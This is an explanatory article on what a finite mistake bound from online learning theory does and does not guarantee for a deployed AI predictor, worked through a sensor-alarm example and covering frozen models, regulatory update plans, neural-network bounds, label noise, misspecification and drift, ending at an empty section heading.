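# What a finite mistake bound certifies about a deployed AI predictor

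## Mistake bounds and the example used throughout

A mistake bound for a learning algorithm is a proven limit on the number of wrong predictions it makes, no matter how many predictions it makes or what order its inputs arrive in. Mistake bounds belong to online learning, the part of learning theory that studies algorithms that keep learning while in use. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gave the subject its standard form, and researchers still prove new bounds for components of AI systems. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on the number of wrong verdicts given by learned verifiers, which check a language model's reasoning one step at a time. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) proves similar bounds for an idealised text generator, where a mistake is any output outside the target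 language.

Someone who has to approve a deployed predictor may well see a mistake-bound theorem cited as evidence that the predictor is reliable. The strength of that evidence depends on the theorem's conditions, which are easiest to see in an example small enough to compute in full.

### One round at a time

The *learner* is the algorithm that predicts, receives the true answer and updates itself. It works in rounds:

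1. An input arrives.
2. The learner predicts the input's label, which here is always one of two.
3. The true label arrives. This step is called *label feedback*.
4. The learner updates itself, and the next round begins.

A *mistake* is a round in which the prediction differs from the true label. There is no separate training phase. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Online Learning*, gives the example of forecasting each night whether it will rain the next day. The forecaster then sees whether it rained, so each day is first a test and then training data.

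Suppose a sensor's scale has 1,023 steps, and its alarm should sound when the reading lies inside one band of consecutive steps, say 600 to 640, and stay silent otherwise. The learner isn't told where the band is. For each reading, it predicts "alarm" or "no alarm", and then an engineer inspects the machine and reports which was right. Daga and Ramu (2026) work out the exact mathematics of this case in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* As a practical example of such rules, they mention systems that check aircraft landing-gear actuators against fault thresholds.

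The *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate rules assumed to include the true one. Here it contains one rule for each possible band. A band has a lower edge and an upper edge at or above it, which gives 1,023 × 1,024 / 2 = 523,776 bands. One more rule, "never alarm", covers a sensor with no dangerous band and brings the total to 523,777 rules.

A sequence of inputs and labels is *realizable* if a single rule in the class agrees with every label in it. The guarantee covers realizable sequences only. Some restriction of this sort is unavoidable, because an opponent who could choose labels freely would just declare every prediction wrong, as Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, point out. (If no rule in the class fits the real sensor, the bound lapses.)

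The *version space* is the set of rules in the class that agree with every label so far. It starts as the whole class, and each new label either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. On a realizable sequence it never becomes empty, because the true rule agrees with every label.

### The guarantee in full

Write H for the hypothesis class and A for the learner. The worst case for A is

M(A, H) = the largest number of rounds t in which A's prediction differs from h(xₜ), over all rules h in H and all input sequences x₁, x₂, x₃, …

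and any number at least as large as M(A, H) is a mistake bound for A on H. In words: for every rule in the class, for every sequence of inputs, and at every moment in that sequence, the learner has made at most M mistakes in total. Kanade, in *Mistake-Bounded Learning*, writes out the last of these conditions explicitly. It means that the bound is a running cap, which holds after ten rounds and after ten billion.

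M is fixed before anyone picks the rule or the inputs, so the same number covers all of them. A weaker theorem might give a finite number for each rule separately, with no single number that covers every rule. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a bound of this weaker kind for an infinite list of languages. It grows with the logarithm of the target language's position in the list, so an assessor who does not know the target cannot calculate it. For a finite list, they prove a single bound that covers every language, equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of languages, rounded down.

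"Every sequence" includes sequences that an adversary builds while watching the learner. The adversary may study everything the learner has done so far and choose the next input to exploit its weaknesses. It need not settle on a true rule in advance, as long as some rule in the class still fits all the labels it has given. If the learner is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction after the same history, adapting to it gives the adversary no advantage over fixing the list of inputs in advance, because the adversary could simulate the learner beforehand and write the whole list down.

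The main attraction of a mistake bound over the more usual kind of evidence is that its statement involves no probability. The usual evidence is a *holdout test*, which measures the error rate of a frozen model (a predictor that no longer changes once it is deployed) on labelled examples that nobody used to build it. The standard assumption for extending that rate to new inputs is that the examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they are drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out this assumption and the others that accompany it. Readings from a sensor on an ageing machine may not satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, but a mistake bound does not require it.

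### Eighteen mistakes by majority vote

The simplest learner with a good bound is the *halving algorithm*. For each reading, it predicts the label given by most of the rules in the version space, breaking ties arbitrarily. When the true label arrives, it discards every rule that predicted incorrectly.

Each mistake the learner makes removes at least half of the rules in the version space, because at least half of them voted for the wrong label. After M mistakes, at most |H| / 2^M rules remain, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. The true rule is always among them, so |H| / 2^M is at least 1, and therefore M is at most log₂ |H|.

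For the alarm, log₂ 523,777 is a hair under 19. Mistakes come in whole numbers, so the learner makes at most 18.

Sutherland and Hu also analyse a learner that follows any one surviving rule. Each mistake is certain to remove only that rule, so the same style of counting gives a bound of 523,776. Any learner that remembers its labels never errs twice on the same reading, which gives a tighter bound of 1,023. Majority voting lowers this to 18.

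Here is how the first four rounds could go if the true band runs from 600 to 640.

| Reading | Rules for "alarm" | Rules for "no alarm" | Prediction | True label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 262,144 | 261,633 | alarm | no alarm | 261,633 |
| 620 | 43,632 | 218,001 | no alarm | alarm | 43,632 |
| 700 | 34,992 | 8,640 | alarm | no alarm | 8,640 |
| 630 | 7,560 | 1,080 | alarm | alarm | 7,560 |

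The learner gets the first three predictions wrong, a poor start but well within its guarantee of at most 18 mistakes. The second mistake removes far more than half of the candidate rules, and the correct prediction in the fourth round removes some too. With 7,560 rules left, the learner can make at most 12 more mistakes by the same argument, so the bound for this run drops from 18 to 15.

Littlestone traced the halving idea to 1972 work by Barzdin and Freivald, to Mitchell, whose term "version space" he adopted, and to Angluin. He also noted that his way of counting mistakes was essentially Barzdin and Freivald's model. His own contribution was an exact account of how well any learner can do.

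### Why no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer

An adversary can force any deterministic learner for the alarm to make 18 mistakes. It first presents reading 512 and labels it "alarm", whatever the learner predicts. The lower edge of the band must then lie in steps 1 to 512 and the upper edge in steps 512 to 1,023, which leaves 512 possibilities for each. The adversary next presents reading 256 and gives the label the learner did not predict. If the learner predicts "alarm", the label is "no alarm", and the lower edge lies in 257 to 512. If the learner predicts "no alarm", the label is "alarm", and the lower edge lies in 1 to 256. Either way, the learner has made a mistake and 256 possibilities remain for the lower edge. Nine such steps reduce the 512 possibilities to 1 and force nine mistakes, and the same procedure on the upper edge forces nine more. Exactly one band then fits every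 label the adversary gave, so the sequence is realizable.

Eighteen is therefore the smallest mistake bound that any deterministic learner can guarantee for this class in the realizable case. This number is called the class's *Littlestone dimension*. Littlestone showed that it equals the depth of the deepest tree of questions an adversary can use in this way, where each node is an input with a branch for each of the two answers, and each path from top to bottom fits some rule in the class. He also gave a learner that always attains this bound. It works like halving, except that on each input it compares the Littlestone dimensions of the two groups of rules instead of their sizes, and predicts the answer given by the group with the larger dimension. *Agnostic Online Learning*, by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, later introduced the name and extended the theory to sequences that no rule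 in the class fits.

Daga and Ramu have an exact formula for bands on a scale of any length, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean. It gives a bound of 18 mistakes for every scale from 895 to 1,278 steps, so the example does not depend on having exactly 1,023 steps. On scales of this size, roughly doubling the number of steps adds two mistakes, one for each edge of the band.

Counting the rules gives the right answer here partly by luck. Daga and Ramu find that the halving bound is one higher than the Littlestone dimension for 62,063 of the scale lengths below 100,000. The gap is much wider for some other classes. If the engineers knew that the dangerous band was exactly one step wide, there would be 1,023 candidate rules, and counting them would give a bound of 9. But a learner that predicts "no alarm" until it is wrong would make at most one mistake, because that mistake would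 reveal the band. Littlestone used an example of this form to show that log₂ |H| can be far higher than the best possible mistake bound.

The dimension can also be infinite. Sutherland and Hu give the standard case, a threshold on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The adversary always presents the midpoint of the interval in which the threshold could still lie and declares the prediction wrong. It can do this forever because each remaining interval has a midpoint. A band that reaches the top of the scale is a threshold, so the alarm would have no finite mistake bound if its scale were continuous instead of divided into steps.

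The figure of 18 applies to deterministic learners. A randomised learner, which tosses coins before it predicts, can make fewer mistakes on average, provided the adversary cannot see the current round's coins. According to *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025), the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes is between half the Littlestone dimension and the full dimension. For the alarm, Daga and Ramu's bounds put this expected number between about 9.4 and 10, though a single run can exceed it.

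The bound is also a worst case, and a learner with a smaller bound can make more mistakes on ordinary data. Daga and Ramu compared a learner that guarantees at most 18 mistakes with a more obvious one, which predicts "no alarm" until it meets its first alarm and then searches for the two edges. The adversary opens with reading 512, which the obvious learner gets wrong before its two searches begin, so its worst case is 19. They then drew the true rule at random 1,000 times and presented the 1,023 readings in random order. The learner with the guarantee of 18 made 9.0 mistakes on average and never more than 15. The obvious learner averaged 6.8 and never made more than 12. If the readings arrive in random order, an assessor who picks the learner with the smaller bound picks the wrong one. The reason for choosing by the bound is that the assessor doesn't know how the readings will arrive.

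An assessor given a mistake bound of 18 should first establish which system the bound covers and whether it is small enough to be useful. The assessor should then check the theorem's two conditions, that some rule in the class is always right and that the true label is revealed after every prediction. If both hold, the assessor still has to work out when the permitted mistakes could occur and how much harm they could do before comparing the bound with what a holdout test would have shown.

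## Which system the bound covers, and how large the number is

### The guarantee belongs to the learner

The alarm's guarantee of at most 18 mistakes holds for a learner that keeps updating. If a vendor runs the learner for a while, then stops the updates and ships the resulting model, the guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose the alarm uses the halving algorithm, breaks ties by predicting "alarm", and faces the adversary described earlier. After nine mistakes, the only lower edge still possible is 512. The next reading is 768. The surviving rules split 256 to 256, so it predicts "alarm". The true label is "no alarm", so this is the tenth mistake. The remaining 256 rules all start at 512 and end between 512 and 767, inclusive.

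If the engineers freeze the model here, its majority vote will sound the alarm from 512 to 640 and stay silent everywhere else. If the true band runs from 512 to 700, the frozen model is wrong on 60 steps of the scale. If the machine then settles at 680, the model misses the alarm every time, however many readings there are. A model that was still updating would miss it once, discard the 168 rules whose band ends below 680, and never err on that reading again. From the tenth mistake onwards, it could make at most eight more.

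One wrong step on the scale is enough to cause this, because inputs can repeat. So the worst-case count for a frozen model is either zero or unlimited, and it is zero only if the model matches the true rule everywhere. For the alarm, an engineer can check for that by waiting until a single rule is left in the version space. A neural network offers no such check. (Standard conversions do turn a learner with a mistake bound into a frozen model with a guarantee, but it is a probabilistic guarantee for i.i.d. inputs.)

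Many systems fall between these extremes because engineers update them in batches. If they collect labels all month and update the alarm on the last day, any month with a mistake still removes at least half of the version space, so there can be at most 18 bad months. But the model doesn't change during the month, so it can repeat one mistake on every reading. With 10,000 readings a month, the bound becomes 180,000 mistakes, and an adversary who presents the same reading all month can force that many.

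A learner can skip updates after correct predictions without weakening the mistake bound. The halving argument relies only on the rules removed after mistakes, so an alarm that updates after every mistake and at no other time is still guaranteed to make at most 18 mistakes. It therefore updates at most 18 times in its lifetime, few enough for a person to review each update before the next reading.

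### How deployed models change

Most AI models in use in 2026 have parameters that stay fixed between releases. A chatbot may use a correction later in the same conversation, or save it as a note, without any change to its parameters. A mistake bound for such a system would need a proof that covers how it uses its notes.

Regulation can also limit updating, as it does for medical devices. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). However, if the FDA has authorised a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and installing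 them, and their likely impact.

The FDA does not rule out continuous learning. In the 2024 version of the same guidance, it says it will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on those updates. A manufacturer that makes a change listed in its plan, but by a method the plan does not describe, will probably need a new submission.

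Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had an authorised plan of this kind (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). In November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

An update under a plan can be very different from online learning. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. Its developers retrained the model and evaluated it on a locked test set. The new version had to meet the original sensitivity and specificity targets before deployment, so the evidence for it was a holdout test. In the European Union, a substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined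 the change in advance, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

Limits on updates also change the guarantee. Suppose the alarm's plan lets an edge move by at most 10 steps per update. The model above, with its upper edge at 640, would then miss a reading of 700 six times before the edge reached it, while an unrestricted learner would miss it once. The restricted alarm may still have a finite mistake bound, but that bound has to be proved. Rolling back to an earlier version also erases what the alarm has learned since then, so it can repeat those mistakes.

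An assessor should therefore check whether the deployed system runs the algorithm in the theorem, with the same updates at the same times. If it doesn't, the bound doesn't cover it.

### When a finite number is too large to matter

A predictor that makes T predictions cannot make more than T mistakes. A mistake bound M is therefore *vacuous* (it rules nothing out) until the number of predictions exceeds M. The alarm takes one reading a minute, so it passes that point after 18 minutes. After a year, or 525,600 readings, 18 mistakes would be an error rate of about 0.003%.

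Now take a neural network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each. It has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits in total, so it has 2 to that power possible settings, and the counting argument gives a bound of

log₂ |H| ≤ 8 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹ mistakes

on any yes-or-no task that some setting performs perfectly. At one prediction a second, the network would need about 4,000 years to make that many predictions, right or wrong.

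This is only an upper limit. Many settings compute the same function, and even when all the functions differ, the Littlestone dimension can be far below the logarithm of the class size. For the one-step band, the dimension was 1 and the logarithm was 9. So counting gives no useful assurance that a large network won't make billions of mistakes, but it doesn't show that the network must make that many. The limit also applies to the halving algorithm, which would have to run every setting of the network before each prediction. No computer could do that, and developers train networks by gradient descent, which the argument doesn't cover.

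The same counting gives a finite bound for any class of rules that fits in a fixed amount of memory, so knowing only that a bound is finite is not informative. For example, thresholds on a continuous scale have no finite bound, but if the engineers store the threshold as a 32-bit number, there are 2³² candidates and the best possible bound is exactly 32 mistakes. Each extra bit of precision raises that bound by one.

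A more flexible class has a larger mistake bound. If the alarm's dangerous readings could form up to two separate bands, Daga and Ramu's formula for unions of bands gives a smallest possible guarantee of 33 mistakes instead of 18. For up to ten bands, it is 121. For up to 512 bands, any pattern of labels is possible, so the learner is just memorising, and the guarantee is 1,023 mistakes, one for every step on the scale.

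### Bounds for neural networks

Counting doesn't use the network's structure, so a proof that does might give a smaller bound. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) studies networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1. Each first-layer neuron splits the input space with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. If inputs can come arbitrarily close to that boundary, there is no limit on the number of mistakes, even for a network with one neuron and one input, for the same reason as with a threshold on a continuous scale. The main results therefore depend on a *margin*, meaning that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and none comes within a distance γ of any first-layer boundary.

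With a margin, the best possible number of mistakes depends mainly on a geometric count, TS(d, γ), where d is the number of input dimensions. It is the largest number of points that can be placed in the ball so that, for any two of them, some hyperplane separates the two and lies at least γ from all the placed points. Daniely and colleagues give a learner that makes at most about TS(d, γ)/γ² mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that for some networks every deterministic learner can be forced to make roughly TS(d, γ) mistakes.

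For margins up to 1/2, they bound the count by

max{ (2⌊1/(2γ√d)⌋)ᵈ, d } ≤ TS(d, γ) ≤ (1.5/γ)ᵈ

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 100 input dimensions and a margin of 0.05, the lower limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The construction behind it is simple. Take a cube inside the ball, cut it in half along each of the 100 directions, and put a point at the centre of each of the 2¹⁰⁰ cells. The later layers of a large enough network can give these points any combination of labels, so the label of one point tells the learner nothing about the others. An adversary can declare every prediction wrong.

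Further assumptions bring the number down. If the output depends on only k directions in the input space, k replaces d in the upper bound. For three directions and a margin of 0.1, that gives at most about 340,000 mistakes, before constants and logarithmic factors. If every neuron in every layer has a margin of γ, the bound no longer depends on the number of input dimensions and is roughly log(Y)/γ^(4L+2) for Y possible labels and a network of depth L. For a margin of 0.1, the main factor, 1/γ^(4L+2), is 10¹⁰ at depth 2 and 10⁴² at depth 10.

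These figures would be hard to use in an approval. The margin depends on an unknown true network and on inputs that have not arrived yet, so nobody can measure it in advance. Daniely and colleagues have a version of their learner that does not need to know the margin, but it raises the bound to about the fourth power, which turns 10¹⁰ into 10⁴⁰. The learner also needs an enormous amount of computation. Even in the most favourable settings, it takes a vote among more than (1/γ)^(1/γ) candidate predictors, or 10¹⁰ for a margin of 0.1, and updates them in every round. Daniely and colleagues leave efficient learning as an open problem. Their results are valuable for showing which networks can be learned under adversarial inputs, but the bound does not apply to a network that a developer trains in the ordinary way.

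### A power grid with unknown wiring

Some mistake bounds cover systems that act instead of predicting labels. For these, a mistake is a time step at which the system fails a stated requirement. Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, proved a general theorem of this kind. It assumes that the engineers lack an exact model of the system but know a set of models that contains the true one. At each step, the controller does two things:

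1. It picks a model that fits everything observed so far, changing its previous pick no more than necessary.
2. It chooses an action that should work for every model within a distance ρ of the pick.

Let K be the largest number of mistakes the controller can make while its picks stay within ρ of the truth. If it makes more than K, the picks must have moved by a distance comparable to ρ. The total distance they can move is limited, because the set of models that fit the data only ever shrinks. Ho and colleagues turn this into the bound

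number of mistakes ≤ K × (2cD/ρ + 1)

where D is the diameter of the original set of models. The *competitive ratio* c measures how much farther the picks may travel than the shrinking of the set requires. Under weaker conditions, Ho and colleagues prove only that the number of mistakes is finite, with no figure attached.

*Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies this theorem to an electricity grid whose operator doesn't know exactly how the lines connect. The controller must keep the voltage at every bus, or connection point, within 5% of its nominal value by adjusting reactive power, a component of alternating-current power that affects voltage. It makes no mistakes when its pick is close enough to the truth, and the formula then applies with K set to 1.

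The theorem uses a simplified, linear model of power flow and makes three assumptions. The first is that changes in supply and demand disturb the voltages by at most a known amount per step. The second is that the true model of the grid lies in a known convex set. The third is that the controller has enough reactive power to bring every voltage inside its limits, with some margin, whichever model in the set is true.

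Yeh and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on a 56-bus Southern California Edison grid. Describing the grid takes 1,540 unknown numbers for the lines and one for the size of the disturbances, so the controller searches a space of m = 1,541 dimensions. They picked the models with a simple projection method, which has c = π(m − 1)m^(m/2), or about 10²⁴⁶⁰. A method based on a geometric centre called the Steiner point lowers c to m/2, or about 770, but is too slow to compute in so many dimensions.

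Even a ratio of 770 would not have made the bound useful. In the simulation, ρ is about 0.028, and D is at least 200 from the uncertainty about disturbances alone. The formula then allows more than 11 million violations. The simulation covered one day in 14,400 six-second steps, so the controller could break the voltage limits continuously for two years without exceeding its bound.

The observed counts were far lower:

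| What the controller knew at the start | Steps with a violation, linear model | Steps with a violation, realistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the wiring | 662 | 16 |
| The wiring among 14 buses | 917 | 0.5 |
| The wiring and line parameters among 14 buses | 1,086 | 0.5 |
| The whole grid | 88 | 0 |

These are averages over four random starting points, except where the controller knew the whole grid, and the spread is wide (the first figure has a standard deviation of 435). Still, in the linear model, partial knowledge was associated with more violations, even though it shrinks the original set of models and so lowers the bound. The bound is a poor predictor of the controller's behaviour, even when used only to rank cases.

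The bound did not strictly apply to these runs. It assumes a reactive power range of more than ±0.528 megavars, but the simulated controller had ±0.24. To save computation, the program also checked each candidate model against 100 past observations instead of the full history. The low counts are encouraging, but they should be judged as test results for a controller closely related to the one the bound covers.

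### Worst-case guarantees and ordinary data

Even a small bound that does apply describes only the worst case. At 1,023 steps, and at every other length Daga and Ramu tried, the obvious alarm learner did better on average than the learner with the smallest possible guarantee. The table calls the obvious learner "simple" and the other "optimal".

| Steps on the scale | Guarantee, optimal | Guarantee, simple | Average mistakes, optimal | Average mistakes, simple |
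|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 7 | 3.12 | 2.67 |
| 63 | 10 | 11 | 5.07 | 3.99 |
| 255 | 14 | 15 | 7.07 | 5.36 |
| 1,023 | 18 | 19 | 9.01 | 6.79 |
| 4,095 | 22 | 23 | 10.96 | 8.04 |

The simple learner's guarantee is always one mistake worse than the optimal learner's, but the simple learner always makes fewer mistakes on average, by a margin that grows from about half a mistake to almost three. This may be partly because the optimal learner sometimes has to predict "alarm" before it has seen any alarms. That precaution prevents a mistake against an adversary, but it may often be wasted on random data.

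However, the worst case can occur by chance. On scales of up to 255 steps, the optimal learner's worst random trial had as many mistakes as its guarantee allows.

The averages assume a random rule and readings in random order with no repeats. A real machine might idle near one reading for weeks and then drift. An assessor with recorded readings and labels can replay them through both learners, and the results are more informative about that machine than either column of averages.

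Some theory covers inputs that are neither random nor adversarial. In *Online Classification with Predictions*, Raman and Tewari (2024) note that real inputs are often easy to forecast, as with daily temperatures, which rarely swing wildly within a week. They prove that giving the learner good forecasts of future inputs can cut its expected number of mistakes well below the worst case, and that the worst-case guarantee still holds if the forecasts are bad.

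Knowing the readings in advance can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. If the alarm has a single threshold on a continuous scale, no finite mistake bound exists. But suppose the learner knows the next million readings and lacks only their labels. At most 1,000,001 thresholds differ on those readings, so the halving algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes. This limit rises slowly with the number of readings, so it isn't a mistake bound in the strict sense. It also depends on the readings being predictable. The assessor would have to check that, and it could stop being true if someone had a reason to manipulate the readings.

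## Checking that some rule in the class is always right

The guarantee of at most 18 mistakes assumes that some single band fits all the labels the alarm receives. If none does, the alarm can run exactly the algorithm in the theorem and still make thousands of mistakes. This assumption, called the realizability condition, is about the machine, the people who run it and the engineers who inspect it, so checking the proof can't show whether it holds.

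### What one wrong label does to the proof

The halving argument uses realizability only to ensure that the learner never discards the true rule. Majority voting ensures that each mistake removes at least half of the version space, whatever the labels are.

Suppose the true band runs from 600 to 640, and the engineer wrongly reports "no alarm" for a reading of 620. The learner discards every band that contains 620, including the true one, and cannot restore them. Readings of 610 and 630 then arrive, and the engineer correctly labels both "alarm". Any band that contains 610 and 630 also contains 620, so the version space is now empty and every later vote is a tie at zero. If the learner breaks ties by predicting "alarm", it will make a mistake on every harmless reading from then on, so the single wrong label has removed any limit on the total number of mistakes.

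The assumption that some rule in the class is always right can fail in four ways, and each needs a different fix. The labels may be wrong, the true rule may lie outside the class, the rule may change over time, or people may alter the inputs in response to the predictor.

### Wrong labels

The simplest repair is to start again. Suppose a learner makes at most d mistakes in the realizable case, and at most k labels disagree with the true rule. Run the learner until it has made d + 1 mistakes, restart it with the full class, and repeat. No rule can agree with every label in a run that contains d + 1 mistakes, because the realizable bound would then have held. So the true rule disagrees with at least one label in every such run. It disagrees with at most k labels in total, so at most k runs can end in a restart. Those runs contribute k(d + 1) mistakes, and the last, unfinished run adds at most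 d:

number of mistakes ≤ k(d + 1) + d

For the alarm, d is 18, so the bound is 208 mistakes with 10 wrong labels and 19,018 with 1,000. The learner doesn't need to know k. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) proves this bound for a wide range of learning protocols. In one of them, a teacher explains each correction by naming a feature that distinguishes the new example from an old one. The paper shows that no learner can do much better than restarting on some problems of that kind. Much better learners do exist for plain labels.

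Restarting is wasteful because it throws away everything the learner knows. The weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced, keeps every rule but trusts some less than others. Each rule starts with a weight of 1, the learner predicts by weighted vote, and it halves the weight of every rule that was wrong. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side and loses half its value, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After M mistakes, the total is at most |H| × (3/4)ᴹ. The true rule was wrong at most k times, so its own weight is still at least 1/2ᵏ. The total can't be smaller than that, and therefore

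M ≤ (k + log₂ |H|) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 × (k + log₂ |H|)

With 1,000 wrong labels, this gives 2,455 mistakes for the alarm, about an eighth of the restart bound.

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, work out what is optimal. As in the realizable case, the best deterministic bound equals the depth of the deepest tree of questions an adversary can use, except that each path may now disagree with some rule up to k times. A tree of depth M has 2ᴹ paths. A single rule can account for only those paths that disagree with it at most k times, and there are C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, k) of them, where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds out of M. So M can't exceed the largest number for which

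2ᴹ ≤ |H| × [C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, k)]

For the alarm, this gives 53 mistakes with 10 wrong labels and 2,218 with 1,000.

The adversary described earlier gives a lower limit on the number of mistakes. After it has forced 17 mistakes, two bands remain, and they differ on one step of the scale. The adversary can present that step 2k + 1 more times and contradict every prediction. One of the two bands is wrong in at most k of those rounds, so the sequence is allowed, and the learner has made 2k + 18 mistakes.

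| Wrong labels | Bound with restarts | Bound for weighted majority | Best possible deterministic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 45 | 18 |
| 1 | 37 | 48 | 20 to 23 |
| 10 | 208 | 69 | 38 to 53 |
| 1,000 | 19,018 | 2,455 | 2,018 to 2,218 |

In general, Filmus and colleagues put the best deterministic mistake bound at 2k plus a term proportional to d, plus at most a term of order √(kd). For a randomised learner, the best expected number of mistakes is k plus terms of order √(kd) and d. When many labels are wrong, each one therefore adds about two mistakes for a deterministic learner and about one for a randomised learner, compared with 19 for an alarm that restarts.

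All these figures count mistakes against the recorded labels, so a wrong prediction isn't counted if it matches a wrong label from the engineer. There can therefore be up to k more real errors than recorded mistakes.

The assessor also needs a value for k that covers the system's whole life. Vendors are more likely to know a rate, such as one wrong label in every 1,000. At one reading a minute, that is about 526 wrong labels a year, so k grows without limit and there is no finite bound on recorded mistakes.

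The outlook is much better if the wrong labels are random. Ben-David and colleagues assume that each label is wrong with probability at most γ, which is below one half. They count mistakes against the true rule instead of the recorded labels. For a finite class, they give a randomised learner whose expected number of real mistakes is at most

ln |H| / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ)))

If one label in ten is wrong, this comes to about 33 mistakes for the alarm, however long it runs. The engineer would make about 52,560 labelling errors in the first year. The alarm can do better than the engineer because correct labels eventually outweigh random errors on a reading. Errors don't cancel out this way if the engineer mislabels the same kind of fault every time, or is tired and mislabels a whole shift. So a vendor who relies on this result needs evidence about how the labelling errors arise as well as how common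 they are.

### A true rule outside the class

Now suppose every label is correct, but the machine has two dangerous bands, 250 to 350 and 650 to 750. The alarm's class still contains only single-band rules, so it is misspecified. The readings cycle through 300, 500 and 700, whose correct labels are "alarm", "no alarm" and "alarm". Any single band that contains 300 and 700 also contains 500, so every rule in the class is wrong at least once per cycle. The best rule makes 1,000 mistakes in 3,000 rounds.

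A halving learner that restarts whenever its version space empties does worse:

| Reading | Rules for "alarm" | Rules for "no alarm" | Prediction | True label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 217,200 | 306,577 | no alarm | alarm | 217,200 |
| 500 | 157,200 | 60,000 | alarm | no alarm | 60,000 |
| 700 | 0 | 60,000 | no alarm | alarm | 0 |

After the third reading, the learner restarts and repeats the same three mistakes, so it is wrong in all 3,000 rounds. The number of mistakes depends on the readings. With readings of 512, 800 and 900 and the same pattern of labels, the learner gets the first two right and errs only on the third, making 1,000 mistakes. It can't make fewer on any such cycle, because by the third reading every surviving band contains the first reading but not the second, and so wrongly predicts "no alarm".

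The bounds for k wrong labels still apply here if k is the number of times the best single band is wrong. But k rises by one in every cycle, so these bounds don't set a fixed limit either.

A larger class can restore the guarantee. If the alarm's class includes all rules with up to two bands, some rule fits every label, and the two-band guarantee of at most 33 mistakes applies. Daga and Ramu derive that figure from a formula for the shortest scale on which an adversary can force a given number of mistakes. The formula uses the number of steps plus one, which is 1,024 for the alarm. With two bands, the adversary needs a value of 9 to force six mistakes, 11 for seven, 13 for eight and 15 for nine. After that, every four extra mistakes double the value needed. Forcing 33 mistakes takes 15 doubled six times, or 960, which is within the alarm's 1,024. Forcing 34 takes 9 doubled seven times, or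 1,152, which is too large. Counting the rules gives a slightly weaker guarantee, because there are about 45.5 billion of them and the halving bound is therefore 35.

Allowing for a second band weakens the assumption but raises the mistake bound by 15, even if the second band does not exist. This is often worthwhile in a safety case, because a bound of 33 mistakes under an assumption that holds is more useful than a bound of 18 under one that fails. If the engineers kept adding bands until the class contained every pattern of labels, the only assumption left would be that a given reading always gets the same label.

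Even a pattern of bands can fail when every label is correct. If a reading of 620 is dangerous when the machine is hot and harmless when it is cold, no pattern of bands fits both cases. The alarm would need temperature as a second input, which would require a new class and a new bound.

When no rule fits, the usual fallback is a bound on *regret*, the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number made by the best single rule in hindsight. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its expected regret over T rounds below √(½ T ln |H|), whatever the labels, provided it randomises its predictions and nobody chooses a label after seeing the prediction. For the single-band alarm, this comes to about 1,860 extra mistakes in a year of 525,600 readings, or 0.35% of readings. But if the machine cycles through 300, 500 and 700 all year, even the best single band is wrong 175,200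 times, so the learner could make about 177,000 mistakes and still satisfy its regret bound. An assessor given a regret bound should therefore ask for the best rule's error rate, which the theorem doesn't supply.

### A rule that changes over time

A mistake bound holds however the mix of readings changes, but only if the correct label for each reading stays the same. The dangerous band may move as a machine ages. If it runs from 600 to 640 for the first six months and from 700 to 740 for the next six, no single band fits the whole year, even though every label is correct and one band fits each half.

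Restarting works here too. As long as the rule stays the same, a run contains at most 18 mistakes, so any run that reaches 19 must include a change. If the rule changes s times, the learner makes at most 19s + 18 mistakes. That limit is 37 for one change and 6,953 for a change every day for a year, or about 1.3% of the year's readings. Weighted majority, in the form described above, has no such guarantee because its bound depends on how often the best single rule is wrong, which can grow without limit after a permanent change.

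If the band drifts continuously, no finite bound on total mistakes can be proved. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) allows the true rule to change in every round and bounds the learner's error rate at a given time. Its results assume that the inputs are independent samples, whereas a mistake bound is attractive because it needs no probabilistic assumptions. A vendor could instead commit to a maximum number of changes per year, for example by tying the changes to scheduled part replacements. The assessor could then use the formula with s and check the number of changes against maintenance records.

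### People who alter the inputs

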